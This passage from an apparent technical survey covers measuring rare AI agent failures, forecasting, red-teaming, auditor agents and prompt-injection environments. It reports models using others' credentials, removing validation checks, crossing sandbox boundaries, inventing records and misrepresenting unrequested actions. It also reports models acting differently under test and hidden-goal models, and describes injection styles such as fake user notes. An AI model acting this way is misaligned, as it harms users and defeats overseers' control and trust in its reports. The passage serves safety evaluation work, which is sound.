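A final round of importance sampling then corrects for the uneven choice of inputs. At least 10% of its draws come from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 10. This cap limits how much an overlooked kind of failure can distort the estimate. In the earlier password example, such a failure had a weight of 50.

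The method needed up to 156 times fewer test inputs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, and most gains were between about 1.5 and 15 times. On another problem, which the same model got wrong 2.6% of the time, the errors were more spread out and the method saved no test inputs.

The best gains also depended on a definition of failure that would not suit dangerous actions. Kim and colleagues had the model answer each version several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. Voting removes random errors and leaves consistent ones, which are easier to find. For the Gemini problem, the gain was 156 with 16 votes but about 1 with four. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 16, the other 15 runs don't undo the damage, so a safety tester would have to count failures in single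 runs. Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective for such failures.

The search can also improve only when a batch contains a failure, because otherwise the next batch uses the same distribution. With 500 inputs per batch and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 95% of the early batches would contain no failures. A score that distinguishes near misses from safe responses, such as the elicitation probability, would help.

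### Forecasting from a sample of inputs

Developers can't specify the full distribution of tasks that users will send, so they can at best collect a sample, for instance from a trial with a few customers. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the elicitation probabilities in a small sample to forecast how dangerous the worst inputs in a much larger sample will be.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, where a query is a single input to the model. From 1,000 test queries, a developer can read off Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000). For a deployment with 100,000 queries, the developer needs Q(100,000). The method first converts every elicitation probability into a score that rises with p:

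ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, says that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs is the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

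log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set by least squares. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast score, which they convert back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the first of these, which does not follow from the line above.) Since a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks in size by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the developer would forecast an elicitation probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

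The choice of the Gumbel distribution is based on an analogy. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles optimising a model for longer, and a model's errors are known to fall along a similar curve during training. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the line is straight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they measured the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass and no sampling.

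In a second test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (moving its own weights or other important information elsewhere). The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that fit a model to a particular job, and defined p as the probability of the misaligned answer. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an example in which the model could choose to "create new policies", which counted as power-seeking, or to analyse existing ones.

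The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The simpler method in the last column fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
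| Chance of at least one event, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The same, if no test prompt had passed 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The method was therefore usually fairly good but sometimes useless, and a developer has no sure way to tell which forecasts to trust. Larger test sets helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the normal distribution did so in 72%, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

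The low errors for misaligned answers are partly due to easy cases. Anthropic's summary gives an average absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But these averages include questions where at least one test prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not, so a developer wouldn't need a forecast. Without those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. A preference for creating new policies, expressed in a questionnaire, is also weak evidence of what an agent with real permissions would do, and Jones and colleagues say the answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

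Only one experiment estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, as a tester of agents would have to. It sampled 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query, or 500 if too few queries had produced the event, and checked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the method requires fairly high elicitation probabilities, because a query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually not produce the event in 500 outputs.

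More efficient estimates for each query would extend the range of such forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using its own estimates for this, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did something similar with altered copies of a model. The latter estimated the risk of 7,725 harmful queries and used 30% of them to predict the chance that a batch of n unseen queries would include one with a risk above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk at or below τ, this chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were reliable, but the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If the split ignored this, nearly every query had paraphrases in both parts, and the test is weak evidence about new kinds of request.

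All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployed ones. Jones and colleagues could guarantee this because they drew both from the same pool, but real attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. The deployments in the experiments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. The researchers expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but nobody can check this before release.

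### When the test set lacks a type of failure

Even when test and deployment tasks come from the same distribution, a small sample can miss a rare kind of input. In the example above, the developer forecast 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries. Suppose one task in 5,000 is of a different type, with an elicitation probability of 50%. There is an 82% chance that 1,000 test tasks include none of this type. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary tasks, and the line correctly describes how risk grows among them. But the deployment will include about 20 tasks of the dangerous type, which will cause about ten events. If the test set does include one such task, its high score tilts the line, and the forecast will probably be too high.

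*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast's error consists of random noise, which has the same distribution for every model apart from its scale, and terms that depend on the shape of the model's tail. A missing type of input makes these terms large and the forecast too low.

They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the event was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a minority of forecasts were too low, possibly because a single model wrote all their queries from one set of instructions, which made the queries more alike than real users' requests.

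### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures follow the line, rather than improving the forecast as a tester normally would. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the highest scores in the test set, and compare its forecast with the highest scores in the deployment set. The squared error is the training loss. The split has to change at every step because, with a fixed split, the model learned to raise its risk on the particular inputs in the test set, which made the forecast correct without making the tail any more regular.

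One objection to this is that a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In one of the paper's illustrations, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast put the chance of a leak on the worst prompt at 35%, while the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the forecast was now accurate but the model was slightly more likely to leak the password.

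For their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any update that would make an input riskier when the forecast already overestimates its risk. The easiest remaining way to reduce the forecast error is to make the dangerous inputs safer. Any reduction in failures thus comes from this added rule, not from predictability alone.

The main Password Game used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few ended in strings that a program had optimised to make the model reveal it. The researchers chose the proportions so that the test set would almost never contain one of these optimised prompts, while the deployment set almost always would. On passwords the model had not seen in training, their method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks and correcting the forecast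 afterwards without changing the model each reduced it by a factor of less than 20.

Training with the forecast loss and fine-tuning against leaks reduced the probability of a leak on the worst prompt equally, by about 40 orders of magnitude. But the forecast loss changed the model's responses to ordinary conversations over 100 times less than fine-tuning did.

In GridWorld, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, so a test set has only about a 14% chance of including such a layout. The risk score is the agent's regret, the gap between its expected result and the best possible one. Training for predictable failures cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, and training directly against risk cut it by a factor of 2.6. The two methods improved the forecast about equally, by factors of 14 and 15 respectively. A further correction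 to the forecast raised these factors to 52 and 26.

In both experiments, the training pool contained the rare type of input. A developer can't include a type of failure they have never seen, and the results don't show that training on known types makes the forecast accurate for unknown ones. The results are also for the worst case, and a developer can't tell from a safer worst case alone how much the average event probability has fallen.

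A more accurate forecast can be useful even if it doesn't reduce failures. A developer who can trust a forecast of a 1% failure rate on the worst task can restrict the agent's use for that task or delay the release. The developer can't base either decision on a forecast of 0.01% that may be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Long agent tasks

A developer can generate 100,000 short queries in an afternoon, but there are far fewer realistic tasks that take an agent thousands of steps, and many of them will share a codebase or an office environment. If 1,000 tasks come from 20 codebases, and the danger comes from a feature of the codebase such as a readable password file, the developer has in effect drawn only 20 samples. If none of the 20 has the feature, up to 14% of all codebases could still have it at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if the developer had drawn 1,000 codebases independently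 and found none with it. The ten highest scores may also come from a single codebase, in which case a line fitted to them would describe only that codebase.

Repeated runs also take a lot of compute. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass. But an agent can delete a database through countless different series of commands, so the tester has to run whole episodes. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 episodes. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the worst. But a task with an elicitation probability of 1% will produce no event in its first ten runs about 90% of the time, so the tester might well stop testing it.

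Too few runs per task also distort the tail. Suppose all 1,000 tasks have the same elicitation probability of 1%. In 100 runs each, some tasks will show no events and the task with the most will show five or six. The tester would estimate the worst task's probability at 5% or 6%, fit a line to random variation, and forecast still worse tasks in deployment. Rerunning the ten highest tasks and using only the new runs to estimate their probabilities would reveal the mistake.

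A more basic difference is that an agent's actions change its task. A query is complete before the model sees it, whereas an agent told to tidy up a folder discovers the contents as it works, and each command affects what it encounters next. The elicitation probability is therefore defined for a task and its starting environment together. An updated agent may also encounter different hazards, so the tester can't assume that the old version's worst tasks are still the worst.

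GridWorld has none of these complications. The agent sees the whole layout from the start, every move has a fixed result, and Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate the regret exactly. They also report an improvement when they estimated results from sampled episodes, which is closer to what a tester of real agents would do, but this setting was also very different from a language model using tools.

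The distribution of tasks will also shift. People give longer and less closely supervised tasks to agents that have done well, so an agent's success on the tested tasks can make the test set out of date. Jones and colleagues propose repeating the forecast continuously on deployed traffic, which would detect the shift, but only after agents had started the new tasks.

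## Targeted red-teaming for rare failures

Counts and forecasts based on a test sample will miss any rare and dangerous kind of task that the sample lacks. Red-teamers look for such tasks by picking something the agent must never do and trying to construct a situation in which the agent does it.

Work on simulated cars and bodies gives the most complete account of how to combine a targeted search for failures with an estimate of the failure rate. The evidence on language-model agents comes mostly from short tasks with simulated tools.

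### The search loop

Suppose the forbidden outcome is that an agent uses a colleague's password without permission. The red-teamer writes a task that the agent can't finish from its own account, leaves the password in a file that the agent will probably read, runs the agent and reads the episode. If the agent stops and asks the user for help, the red-teamer changes the scenario, for instance by making the user unavailable, and runs the agent again. The loop ends when the agent uses the password or the budget runs out.

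Most attempts don't produce the event, and the red-teamer learns little from its absence alone. By the formula for clean records, the 95% upper confidence bound on the elicitation probability is 95% after one run without the event and 17% after 16 such runs.

How the agent got through the task is more informative. It may never have opened the file, in which case the attempt tested nothing. If it read the password and decided against using it, its reasoning may show why. It may also have tried the password and failed because of a typing error in the file, which is very close to the event. Or it may have said that the setup looked like a test. Each case calls for a different revision.

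Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, measured how much a red-teamer gains from reading failed attempts. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, rework test cases in which an agent running on GPT-5-mini had at first refused to do harm. With three attempts per case, R1 succeeded in 34.2% of the cases when it wrote each version independently. The rate rose to 37.8% when R1 could see its earlier versions and that they had failed, and to 45.6% when it could also see what the agent had done.

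If the agent politely asks for help in all of 50 attempts, however, the episodes contain few hints about what to change.

### Predicting failures from earlier versions

An agent fails much more often early in its training, and the developer usually has records of those failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used these records to train a neural network that predicts how likely a given starting situation is to end in failure. They then tested the finished agent in the situations that the network rated as dangerous.

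They tried this in two simulated environments. In one, the agent drives a car around a track whose shape is set by 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the other, it controls a humanoid's joints and has to keep it standing from a random starting pose. Episodes last up to 3,600 steps for the car and 1,000 for the humanoid. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as the training could have missed the problem.

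The network takes as input the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and in some cases how much random noise the training software was adding to the agent's actions. It outputs f(x), an estimate of the elicitation probability of situation x. To find a failure, the software draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeats until the agent fails. Scoring a situation takes almost no computation compared with running an episode.

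The table gives the number of episodes needed. The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are the numbers needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Aim | Direct sampling | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crash of the car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| First fall of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
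| Failure rate of the car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Failure rate of the humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Finding the first fall took 77 hours of computing time with direct sampling. With the predictor, it took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

Estimating a rate takes more episodes than finding one failure, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure in known proportions. Uesato and colleagues therefore choose each situation with a probability proportional to its ordinary frequency times √f(x), and correct for the uneven choice with importance weights:

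w(x) = Z/√f(x)

Z is the average of √f over ordinary situations, which the software can calculate without running the agent. With the square root, if two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to end in failure, that one gets only ten times as many tests. Testing in proportion to f would leave too few runs for the many low-risk situations, and the occasional failure there would have a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the smallest variance when the tester controls the start of an episode but not the chance events that follow.

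Suppose the network predicts a 25% risk of failure for one task in 100 and a risk of 1 in 10,000 for the rest. Z is then 0.0149. About a third of the tests go to the risky tasks. Each of these tests has a weight of 0.03, and each of the others has a weight of 1.49. If the agent actually fails in 10% of the risky tasks, 1,000 tests will produce about 34 failures and the correct estimate of the failure rate, 0.001. Direct sampling would have produced one failure on average.

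The estimate is correct on average as long as the network never assigns zero risk to a situation in which the agent can fail. Errors that scale every risk estimate by the same factor don't matter. If every estimate is four times too high, √f and Z both double and the weights stay the same.

The weight also depends only on how an episode starts, so it doesn't degenerate over long episodes as it does when the agent itself is altered. But in a long office task, the danger may be hard to predict from the start.

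The estimates also helped to choose between versions of an agent. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Choosing by direct sampling gave an agent that typically fell once in 30,000 episodes, while choosing with the predictor gave one that fell once in 100,000. The last agent saved fell once in 50,000.

### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

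The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed. The savings show that this was largely true in both environments. The rate estimates test the assumption more strictly, because an overlooked kind of failure would have made them erratic. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million directly sampled episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

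The finished agents had evidently learned to handle many of the exact poses that had made earlier versions fall, though similar poses remained difficult. When the researchers started them from the situations in which earlier versions had failed, one of the five humanoid agents never fell, although it still fell from other poses. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 10,000 of these episodes, so finding a fall took some 300 times as many episodes as with the predictor.

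Replaying old crashes found no failures for the car either, but this is weak evidence. Training used sharper bends than the test, and fewer than 20 of the tracks on which earlier versions had crashed could occur in the test.

All the agents in each comparison learned the same task with the same body, usually within one training run. A new language model can differ much more from its predecessor. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at sandbox restrictions, so a predictor trained on their episodes would have rated a blocked sandbox as safe and missed the later model's escape. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents.

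They suggest some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, and the humanoid's predictor was designed to give higher estimates for unfamiliar poses. A tester can also spend half the budget on direct sampling and use that result if it includes several failures. This requires at most twice the budget of direct sampling alone, but if the failure is new and very rare, direct sampling will probably produce no failures.

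### Red-teaming agents that use tools

A short list of numbers can't describe a language-model agent's starting situation, so someone has to write the situations. Zhou and colleagues automate this in two steps. In the first, a model reads a description of the agent's tools and a broad category of harm, such as leaking private information. It lists six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and writes five test cases for each. It can see the cases it has already written, which helps it find different routes to the same harm. The cases averaged 28.4 different sequences of tool calls for each agent and category, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote 30 cases without seeing the others.

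In the second step, the search loop, a red-teamer model rewrites the user's request or the documents the agent will read. It may use rhetorical devices such as urgency, but it has to preserve the original harm. Otherwise it could appear to succeed by switching to something easier.

DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is good at finding attacks that work on agents, but it is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 9,600 test cases and used 1,950 of its successful attempts to train the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In 44% of these examples, the agent had already resisted at least twice. Each example included a short analysis of why the earlier attempts had failed and what to change. They then trained the small model further with GRPO, rewarding successful attacks that stayed faithful to the original case.

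The table shows how often each red-teamer succeeded within three attempts, among the cases the agent had initially refused. In the last two rows, the agent had instructions to put safety first.

| Agent's model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.6% | 25.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.2% | 25.5% | 54.3% |
| o4-mini | 55.8% | 36.8% | 64.3% |
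| GPT-5-mini, safety instructions | 30.6% | 16.5% | 37.2% |
| o4-mini, safety instructions | 41.9% | 22.4% | 50.5% |

The trained model wrote about 3,300 tokens per test case against GPT-5-mini, a third as many as R1. Each token also takes far less compute to generate because the model is over 80 times smaller than R1. A GPT-4.1 judge classified which attempts had succeeded, matching human reviewers on 94 of 100 episodes.

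The small red-teaming model was trained only against GPT-5-mini but was also effective against the other two agents. This is some evidence that language models fail in related ways, though OpenAI made all three, and the red-teaming model could adapt to each agent's responses.

These failures were not rare, since the paper's totals imply that about half of the test cases made the GPT-5 agent misbehave before any rewriting. The simulated tasks were also short, without the large codebases, websites or file stores real agents use, and the agents ran at the lowest reasoning setting to save money. The experiment shows that a cheap model can learn to run the loop, but not how many attempts it would need to make an agent misbehave if that agent resists nearly all of them.

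### Auditor agents

OpenAI runs auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare to appear in routine use or too serious to wait for. These agents vary the model's task and can change any part of its environment, including its files, its tools and the people it deals with. They observe what the model does and adapt the next attempt.

OpenAI reports that the auditors found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Models also tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The company verifies these findings and turns them into fixed tests when its existing tests have a gap. It also uses the elicited failures to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

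OpenAI says only that the auditors receive "considerable compute". It doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, so an outsider can't tell whether a given failure took ten attempts or ten million.

More is public about Petri, an open-source auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes its design and first results. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that sets out a scenario and what to test. The auditor then plays the user, invents tools and writes their responses. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, much as a tester restarts an agent from a saved state. Rolling back is easy because the environment is text that the auditor makes up. A judge model then scores the transcript.

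Some transcripts show no failure because the auditor tested the model poorly. In early versions of Petri, the auditor stopped after one refusal or kept repeating the same request, so Anthropic rewrote its instructions to make it roll the conversation back sooner. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the auditor, it confused its role with that of the model under test about 10% of the time.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each model. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Anthropic also advises researchers to try new seeds on older models that misbehave more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If even those models behave well, the scenario may not tempt models to misbehave. This approach applies the idea of Uesato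 and colleagues by hand, without a failure predictor or an estimated failure rate.

For the same release, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic by placing opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Some models then missed these opportunities altogether, which Anthropic thinks is the likely reason several models took unrequested actions less often. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same score as one that notices it and doesn't misbehave.

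Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version separates the auditor from the model under test so researchers can modify each independently. An add-on called Dish can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

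Anthropic's internal audits are larger. According to the summary page *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, which is only about two sessions per scenario. If a scenario has a 10% chance of eliciting a failure in each session, there is an 81% chance that neither session will elicit one, although the auditor can rewind within a session to try again.

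### Finding an event and measuring its rate

A search can find a failure quickly without revealing how common it is. Uesato and colleagues' guided search needed 33 episodes to make a typical humanoid agent fall. Treating one fall in 33 episodes as the failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of more than 3,000. Their rate estimates are accurate because the software can calculate how much more often it tested each situation than the situation ordinarily occurs.

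When an auditor agent invents a scenario, the tester doesn't know how often it would occur in deployment. Suppose the auditor finds a situation in which an agent deletes a database in half of all runs. If one deployed task in 100,000 leads to this situation, the probability of the event from this source alone is 5 in a million per task, and if no deployed task does, it is zero. The tester would have to estimate the situation's frequency from records of real use, which may contain no clear counterpart to a situation the auditor made up.

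The same problem affects average scores. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the proportion of seed scenarios that could provoke a behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Adding 100 scenarios about passwords would change a model's score even if its behaviour stayed the same. Comparing models on the same scenarios is more useful. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, for instance, found a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

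Even when a test copies a situation faithfully, a behavior may occur at a different rate in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, since those that did better in tests also tended to do better in production.

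A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Suppose the tester knows that the search tries every dangerous situation at least b times as often as it occurs in ordinary use. After n independent episodes without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event probability is then about

3/(b · n)

With direct sampling, b is 1, and the formula is the rule of three. If b were 100, then 1,000 episodes without a failure would give a bound of 0.003%. But b has to hold for every dangerous situation, including those the tester hasn't thought of. In the earlier example with risky and ordinary tasks, the search tests ordinary tasks only 0.67 times as often as they occur. If it finds no failures in 1,000 episodes, the guaranteed bound is 0.45%, which is worse than the 0.3% from direct sampling. To claim a tighter bound, the tester has to trust the predictor's prediction that the ordinary tasks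 are safe. For a search by red-teamers or auditor agents, b may be zero for some dangerous situations, in which case the formula gives no bound.

Researchers can partly measure a search's coverage by planting a flaw and checking whether the search finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in which an investigator agent examined a model trained to have a hidden goal. A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. A system that ran many investigators and combined their findings found it 42% of the time.

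A clean report is weak evidence when the detection rate is 42%. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has such a goal, and the system raises no false alarms, a clean report lowers that chance only to 37%. The detection rate also applies only to flaws like the planted one. Anthropic reports that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but such a model is probably much easier to catch than one that misbehaves in one episode out of 10,000.

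### Severe failures at unknown rates

Developers don't always need to know the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving, so the company should keep the car off the road if it crashes more often than that. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million miles without a crash to show that the car is safe enough. But a single crash in a realistic simulation is a good reason to fix the car long before such a test could be finished.

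The same reasoning applies to agents when the damage is large. Suppose a failure would cost $50 million and the developer runs ten million episodes a year. The expected loss is $500 million a year at a rate of 1 in a million, and $5 million at 1 in 100 million. A $1 million fix is worth making at either rate. The natural rate matters even less for failures that an attacker can trigger, because an attacker who discovers the situation can repeat it at will.

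But a rate of exactly zero would change the answer, so the developer still has to check that the situation could arise. Auditors can produce hundreds of findings, and some depend on contrived circumstances. The fix may also make the agent refuse legitimate work, and the developer can't weigh this loss against the benefit without a rough idea of how often the failure would occur.

Fixing a known case also does not show that the problem is gone. The humanoid agent no longer fell from any of its old starting poses, but it still fell from new ones. After a fix, the red-teamer should therefore search again for new situations of the same kind, adapting the attempts to the repaired agent's behaviour. If the developer only reruns the case that prompted the fix, the agent may pass because it has learned to recognise that one case.

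## Generating adversarial environments

To train an agent to avoid a failure in general, not just in the case that revealed it, a developer needs many different situations in which the failure could occur. Writing these by hand is slow, so researchers have language models generate simulated work environments, such as a hotel booking system or a hospital database, that contain something to tempt or mislead the agent.

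The results below come from agents that use tools, unlike most of the evidence on importance sampling and splitting. But the simulated tasks are short (about 15 steps on average in one of the two main studies), and the agents often fail in them.

### What an environment contains

Suppose the event is again that an agent uses a colleague's password without permission. The generator has to write:

- tools, such as functions for reading a file, logging in and asking an administrator for access
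- a starting state, meaning the files, accounts and permissions that exist at the first step
- a legitimate task, such as a report on last quarter's sales
- a hazard, here a locked folder with the sales figures and a readable note with a colleague's password
- two checks, one for whether the report is correct and one for whether the agent logged in as the colleague

The checks must be separate because an agent that does nothing will never use the password. If the environment is a program that records its state, ordinary code can run both checks without a model judge.

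There must also be a safe way to finish the task. In the example, the administrator could grant access after a few steps. If nobody can open the folder legitimately, the agent must choose between finishing the task and following the rule. Training then teaches it to break the rule if the task reward is larger than the penalty, and to give up at locked folders if the penalty is larger. Some real tasks are impossible within the rules, and a good agent stops and says so. A generator can include such tasks if the first check counts an honest report of the obstacle as success.

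### Hard but possible environments

Adversarially generated environments can be impossible to solve, a problem that predates language-model agents. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained agents in simulated worlds such as mazes, where a program sets the positions of the walls and the goal. Randomly placed walls rarely form anything like a maze. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails does no better, because it can make the task impossible by walling off the goal.

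Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for the difference between the two agents' scores:

regret(θ) = U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)

Here θ is the environment's settings (not model parameters, as earlier), U_θ is the score in that environment, π_P is the agent in training and π_A is the antagonist. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, while the agent in training learns to reduce it. Both agents attempt each environment several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average score of the agent in training from the antagonist's best score.

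The table applies this to the locked folder. An agent gains one point for completing the report and loses one for using the password. The agent in training asks for access half the time and otherwise uses the password.

| Environment | Agent in training | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder open to the agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Folder locked, administrator can grant access | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
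| Folder locked, no permitted way in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's score would choose the last environment, and one that maximises regret would choose the second. As the agent learns to ask for access, its regret there falls to zero, and the adversary has to build a harder environment.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising worst-case regret produces an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such an agent exists. The proof requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to exceed the range of scores within each group. Failing at a possible task then produces more regret than such an agent can ever incur. A large safety penalty can break this condition. If safe completion earns 1, stopping earns 0 and the event earns −10, the failure scores span ten points, but the best failure is only one point below success.

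The method also depends on the antagonist finding the safe solution. If neither agent finds it, the regret is zero and the environment looks impossible. Rare failures also give the adversary almost nothing to learn from. A failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts and carries a one-point penalty adds only 0.0001 to the regret, which is too small to measure in a few attempts. The adversary therefore needs to start from environments where the agent already fails fairly often.

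### ToolHazard

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) automatically builds environments for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a product review. The user's request is harmless, and the attacker can't change the tools or the user's instructions.

GPT-4.1 reads sample requests from two existing datasets and works out what system each request would need, including its records, rules and operations. It then writes the system as a program in which each tool is a function that reads or changes the records and enforces the rules. One model tries out the tools, another checks the results, and the software discards environments with too many errors. This left 191 environments.

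To hide an instruction, the software then looks for free-text fields that one tool can write and another can read, such as a customer's comment. It runs an agent on the harmless task and keeps only the fields that the agent reads. Of the 191 environments, 88 had a suitable field, and Mou and colleagues used 60 for training and 28 for testing. An attacker model invents an unwanted action and appends an instruction to take it to the field, using one of six styles. In one style the instruction is written as a note from the user, and in another it comes with a claim that the task will count as failed unless the agent also follows it.

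Each of the 60 training environments had five tasks, and each task had six styles of attack, which made 1,800 candidates. A filter reduced these to 1,040 by removing faulty constructions and attacks that lay outside the agent's path on the harmless task, which an agent would have passed without ever being exposed to the attack. At the paper's average prices, all this cost about $190 in model fees, not counting environments that failed inspection.

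Mou and colleagues used 711 of the remaining cases for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded episodes. These were successful episodes in environments without an attack, so they taught the model to use tools but not to resist injections. The other 329 cases went into reinforcement learning with GRPO, which ran eight episodes per task and at most 25,600 in total. The reward was

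R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

An agent that completes only the user's task gets a reward of 1, and one that completes only the injected task gets −1. Refusing to act gets 0, so the agent can't earn the full reward by refusing everything.

The table shows the results on ToolHazard's own test and on AgentDojo, an independent prompt injection benchmark. The rows marked "without attacks" show the model after supervised and reinforcement learning in clean environments only.

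| Model and training | ToolHazard: tasks completed | ToolHazard: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, without attacks | 68.9% | 32.4% | 40.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with attacks | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without attacks | 73.9% | 19.3% | 46.5% | 27.1% |
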